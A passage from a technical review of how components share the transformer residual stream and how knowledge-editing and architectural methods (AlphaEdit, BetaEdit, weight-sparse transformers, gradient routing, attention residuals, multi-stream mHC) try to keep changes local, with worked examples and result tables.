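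In GPT-2 small, five of the heads with the largest departures write almost entirely positional information. When Adler and colleagues compared each head's outputs for the same token in different contexts, between 90 and 99 per cent of the variation was in the positional subspace, the part of the stream that represents where a token is in the text. Each head copies the position of the token it attends to. Three attend to the marker at the start of the text, one mostly to the previous token, and one to tokens throughout the context.

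All five heads are in layers 1 and 2, counting from 0. This fits Wang's map, in which the heads in those two layers read GPT-2's position vectors more strongly than chance, while almost all other heads read them less strongly than chance. The two methods are largely independent, since one uses activations and the other uses weights.

These heads come closer than most to having a recognisable write footprint, but between 1 and 10 per cent of the variation lies outside the positional subspace, and a frame rule would need a limit that holds on every input. The heads also write to a region that the position vectors already occupy, so none of them has it to itself.

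### How strict the test is

The size of a measured footprint depends on what has to stay the same. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, show this with small networks that learn arithmetic modulo 97. They remove the weaker directions of a weight matrix and count how many directions must remain. In one network, 65 of 128 directions were enough to preserve 99 per cent of its accuracy on new problems, but at least 122 were needed to keep its outputs within 10 per cent of their original values.

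The difference arises because accuracy depends only on which output is largest, so the outputs can change considerably without changing the answer. A frame rule for activations would need the stricter test, because later components use the activation values themselves. In a one-layer transformer trained on the same problem, the stricter count fell to between 8 and 13 directions per matrix once the network had learned to generalise. Components can therefore have small footprints after training, at least in a network that performs a single task.

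### From possible channels to actual use

Most of the evidence on overlap comes from weights, and Wang stresses that the map shows possible connections, not the information that passes through them. A strong coupling may have no effect on a particular input if the component that writes is inactive. This error is safe for a frame rule, because the rule still holds when a footprint is larger than necessary. Measuring activations carries the opposite risk of missing an overlap, since two components that never interact in a sample of text may interact on the next input.

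Wang's experiments test only copying, so the functions of the other communities remain unknown. Yamagiwa and colleagues studied models with fewer than a billion parameters and left out neurons. Most of these studies are recent preprints, and none measures overlap in a current frontier model.

The comparison is harder in newer models because many use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same key and value matrices. These heads read the same directions for their keys and values, so a write that affects one head's keys affects the keys of every head in the group.

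## Editing and training networks so that the rest stays unchanged

Although the components of trained transformers overlap in the residual stream, researchers have tried to keep a change to one part of a network from affecting the rest. Some edit a finished model, and others build separation into a new one.

An edit's footprint in the weights is the set of weights it changes. A component's footprint in the activations is the part of the residual stream that it reads and writes on a given input. An edit that changes very few weights can still alter the activations on almost every input. Suppose an edit changes one number in the matrix through which a layer's neurons write to the stream. Its modifies clause would list only that number. But the number multiplies one neuron's output, so the layer's write changes whenever that output is not zero, which in GPT-2 is nearly always. The modifies clause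 is correct, but it does not guarantee that any particular answer stays the same, because an answer can depend on every weight in the model.

### Null-space editing

Knowledge editing updates a fact in a trained model, such as who the president of the United States is, without retraining it. The most common methods change the weights of a few early MLPs. Let k be the vector of neuron outputs in one MLP at one token, and let W be the matrix whose columns are the neurons' write directions. The MLP adds Wk to the residual stream. These methods treat W as a memory, in which k is a key for the subject and Wk is the value stored under it. To change the fact, they compute a value v that would lead the model to the new answer, then look for a weight change D that makes (W + D)k close to v.

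The same D changes the value for any other key k′ by Dk′. MEMIT, a method from 2023, includes such side effects in the quantity it minimises. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, require them to be zero for a sample of keys, which they take from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. If these keys are the columns of a matrix K, the requirement is DK = 0, so that

> (W + D)K = WK + DK = WK

AlphaEdit computes a projection N that removes every direction in which the sampled keys have a component, so NK = 0. Any change of the form D = D₀N then meets the requirement that DK = 0. The changes that meet this requirement form the null space of K, and AlphaEdit searches them for the one that best fits the new fact.

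For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, with W = (2, 1). The stored key is (1, 0), and the edit should raise the output for the key (1, 1) from 3 to 7. The smallest change that does this adds (2, 2) to W, but it also changes the output for the stored key. With the constraint, N sets the first number of the change to 0, so D has the form (0, d), and the new fact requires d = 4.

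| Key | Original weights (2, 1) | Unconstrained edit (4, 3) | Constrained edit (2, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), stored | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| (1, 1), edited | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| (1, 0.1), not sampled | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1), not sampled | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The constrained edit leaves the output for the stored key exactly as it was. It changes the output for (1, 0.1), although that key is close to the stored one, and it changes the output for (0, 1) more than the unconstrained edit does. The proof covers only the sampled keys and their combinations.

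The proof is also about a layer's output, not the model's answer. Each token in a prompt has a key in every edited MLP, and the proof guarantees an unchanged answer only if all of these keys are combinations of sampled keys.

### Leaks in the null space

If the sample in the example also contained (0, 1), N would have to remove both directions, and no edit would be possible. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that this usually happens with real data. The sampled keys typically span every direction, so the only change with DK = 0 is zero.

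AlphaEdit avoids this by treating eigenvalues of KKᵀ below 0.01 as 0, which allows edits along the corresponding eigenvectors, where the sampled keys have only small components. If the sampled keys are (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.05), KKᵀ has the eigenvalues 2 and 0.005, and AlphaEdit treats 0.005 as 0. It therefore allows the edit (0, 4), although this changes the output for the first key from 2.05 to 2.25 and for the second from 1.95 to 1.75.

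*BetaEdit* reports that such leaks accumulate. Over 2,000 successive edits to LLaMA3-8B, the total change in the outputs for the sampled keys kept growing, and it was often larger with AlphaEdit than with MEMIT. AlphaEdit's theorem is correct, but it applies to an exact null space, which the working method does not use. The paper's own method, also called BetaEdit, adds a penalty for the leak and recomputes the projection every 1,000 edits to cover facts edited earlier. This reduces the damage without guaranteeing that any output stays exactly the same.

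### Locality after thousands of edits

Researchers usually test editing methods on CounterFact, a collection of false facts to insert into a model. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model prefers the new answer to the old one. Specificity, or locality, is the share of prompts about related subjects for which the model still prefers the correct answer. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B in batches of 100. Specificity fell from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent with AlphaEdit and to 51.6 per cent with MEMIT. With AlphaEdit, the model kept its general abilities through 3,000 edits.

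Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these editing scores and continued to 10,000 edits:

| Edits | LLaMA3-8B: efficacy | LLaMA3-8B: specificity | GPT-J: efficacy | GPT-J: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 89.5% | 15.7% | 83.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 99.8% | 75.7% |
| 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.5% | 48.3% | 51.4% |
| 10,000 | 69.4% | 52.9% | 97.8% | 62.2% |

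Each test compares two answers, so a score near 50 per cent is no better than guessing. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether GPT-J's later recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. LLaMA3-8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, the model also became worse at identifying requests it should refuse.

AlphaEdit failed on Gemma-2, where efficacy reached only 45 per cent. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the cause is the normalization this model applies after each MLP. AlphaEdit assumes that a weight change has a linear effect, but the normalization rescales the MLP's output, which makes the effect nonlinear.

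Making one edit at a time is harder than editing in batches. With single edits, AlphaEdit's efficacy on LLaMA3-8B was zero by 5,000 edits, whereas BetaEdit's was still 73 per cent after 10,000. BetaEdit's specificity fell from 21.8 to 10.2 per cent on a stricter measure that requires the correct answer to be the model's first choice. These edits used keys from the last token of the subject's name, which differs from one fact to the next. When the keys came instead from the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", editing had ruined the model by 2,000 edits, even when the method penalised changes to earlier facts. Edits therefore interfere less if their keys are already nearly separate.

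Calculating all the edits together also helps. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that LLaMA3-8B still works after 10,000 edits calculated jointly, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit fail after 2,000 successive edits. They derive a way of adding edits one by one that gives the same weights as the joint calculation, apart from rounding errors. They also prove upper bounds on the size of the weights. The bound grows in proportion to the number of edits if a method ignores earlier edits, logarithmically if it penalises changes to them, and not at all with the new method. These bounds limit the size of the total change, but not which outputs it affects. The proof assumes that keys span every direction, which leaves no room for edits confined to an exact null space.

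### Damage that locality tests miss

A model can pass the usual locality test and still be badly damaged. Anand used AlphaEdit to make 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B (*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, 2026). The edits succeeded and locality looked normal, but accuracy on MMLU fell from 62.8 to 27.5 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Anand estimated the keys from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000, which may have made the projection less accurate.

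With MEMIT, accuracy on MMLU fell only to 60.5 per cent, but the model became worse at judging evidence. Anand asked it about unedited facts and supplied one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading document. The share of correct answers fell from 59.2 to 45.4 per cent.

MEMIT had changed five matrices, so Anand tested each change separately, measuring how much the model's preference between its own memory and a document varied from fact to fact. All five changes together reduced this variation by 38 per cent, but their separate effects added up to only about 3 per cent. Although the changes have disjoint footprints in the weights, their joint effect cannot be predicted from their separate effects.

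Newer tests check for changes further from the edit. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) tests a range of meanings around the edited subject instead of a fixed list of prompts. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens in random texts. Both test only samples, so neither can show that an edit preserves everything outside its target.

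### Weight-sparse transformers

Another approach is to train a model whose components have small footprints from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

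Each neuron in such a model reads and writes only a few of the numbers in the residual stream. Its footprint is a list of positions, much like the list of heap cells that a command uses. The weights show this list, so one can check whether a neuron reads a particular number directly without running the model. Normalization still makes each value a neuron reads depend indirectly on the other numbers.

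Gao and colleagues then looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could perform each of several simple Python coding tasks. They ablated everything outside the circuit by fixing it at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. The circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark has 12 parts and 9 connections. Zero weights enforce the limits on each neuron, but only tests on sample inputs support the claim that a circuit can perform its task alone.

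Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable.

### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) introduced a method that separates knowledge instead of individual connections. Training normally uses each example to calculate how every weight should change. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, so that examples on a chosen topic update only a chosen group of weights. Deleting that group afterwards should remove the model's knowledge of the topic and leave its other abilities intact. The method also worked when only some of the relevant examples had labels.

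In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested an improved version by training a model on English Wikipedia, confining biology to reserved weights and then deleting those weights. When some labels were wrong, this gave a better balance between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than filtering biology articles out of the training data. Restoring the deleted knowledge took seven times as many training steps as restoring knowledge that another method had suppressed in a finished model.

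For each training example, the mask enforces a modifies clause by preventing the blocked weights from changing. The update is still not local, because the amount by which the permitted weights change depends on the whole model's behaviour. Other weights can also come to depend on the reserved group during training. Researchers therefore have to test whether deleting the group preserves everything else.

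### Storing outputs separately

Attention residuals, a design from 2025, keep the terms of the residual stream's sum apart. As Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, explain, each attention layer or MLP adds its output to a list as a new entry. If s₀ is the token's starting vector and s₁, s₂ and so on are the outputs so far, the next layer reads

> α₀s₀ + α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + …

where the weights α are positive and add up to 1. Each layer has a learned vector that determines how much weight it gives to each entry.

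A write in this design resembles allocating a new heap cell. It never changes existing entries, and it stores each output separately. But reads are not local, because each new entry reduces the weights of all earlier ones, although the ratios between those weights stay the same. For example, two entries with equal scores each receive a weight of ½, but if a third with the same score is added, each receives ⅓. Every layer also reads every earlier entry at least slightly, since no weight is exactly zero.

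Luo and colleagues' version divides each vector into slices and gives each slice its own weights. In models with a billion parameters, it reduced the loss from 2.894 to 2.754, compared with 2.759 for the original design. Separate storage thus need not reduce a model's ability, but it does slow training, which ran at 55 to 88 per cent of the usual speed even with specially written code.

### Several parallel streams

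Some recent models have several residual streams. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, has four, connected by manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC). Each attention layer or MLP reads a weighted sum of the streams and adds its output to each stream with a different weight. A 4 × 4 matrix called a mixer also moves some of each stream's contents into the others.

The design permits separation but does not require it. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how the trained model uses its streams. They calculated an effective number of streams, which is 1 if all the weight falls on one stream and 4 if all four streams have equal weight. The average was 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing, and the most heavily used stream changed from layer to layer.

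The mixers transfer little between streams in the second half of the model. The average that Zhao and colleagues report implies that each stream there receives about 1.8 per cent of its contents from the others at each step, compared with about 9 per cent in the first half. When they replaced the mixers in the second half with ones that keep the streams apart, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 1.9 per cent. The same change in the first half raised it by 41 per cent.

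Small weights can still matter. When each layer wrote only to its three most heavily weighted streams, perplexity rose by 2.7 per cent. With only two, it rose by 14 per cent, and accuracy on a school mathematics test fell from 95.8 to 58.2 per cent.

These experiments suggest how to build an exact frame. If a layer writes to only three of the four streams and no mixer connects the streams, the fourth stays exactly the same during that step. Zhao and colleagues tested the two restrictions only separately. The choice of omitted stream also depends on the token, so one would have to run the model to know which stream is unchanged.

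### The methods compared

The methods meet the four requirements for a useful frame rule to different degrees:

| Method | Parts | Do only compatible parts combine? | Are actions local? | Sign of leaving a part | Basis for preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Directions of keys | No, any keys can be added | Only for sampled keys, with an exact null space | None | Proved for an exact null space, otherwise tested |
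| Weight-sparse transformers | Numbers in the stream | No, writes to the same number merge | Yes, apart from normalization | A nonzero weight outside the part | Enforced for components, tested for circuits |
| Gradient routing | Groups of weights | Yes, the groups are disjoint | No, updates depend on the whole model | None, but the mask blocks outside changes | Enforced for weights, tested for knowledge |
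| Attention residuals | Stored outputs | Yes, each has its own entry | Writes are, reads are not | None | Enforced for stored outputs |
| mHC | Four streams | No, writes to the same stream merge | No | None | Tested |
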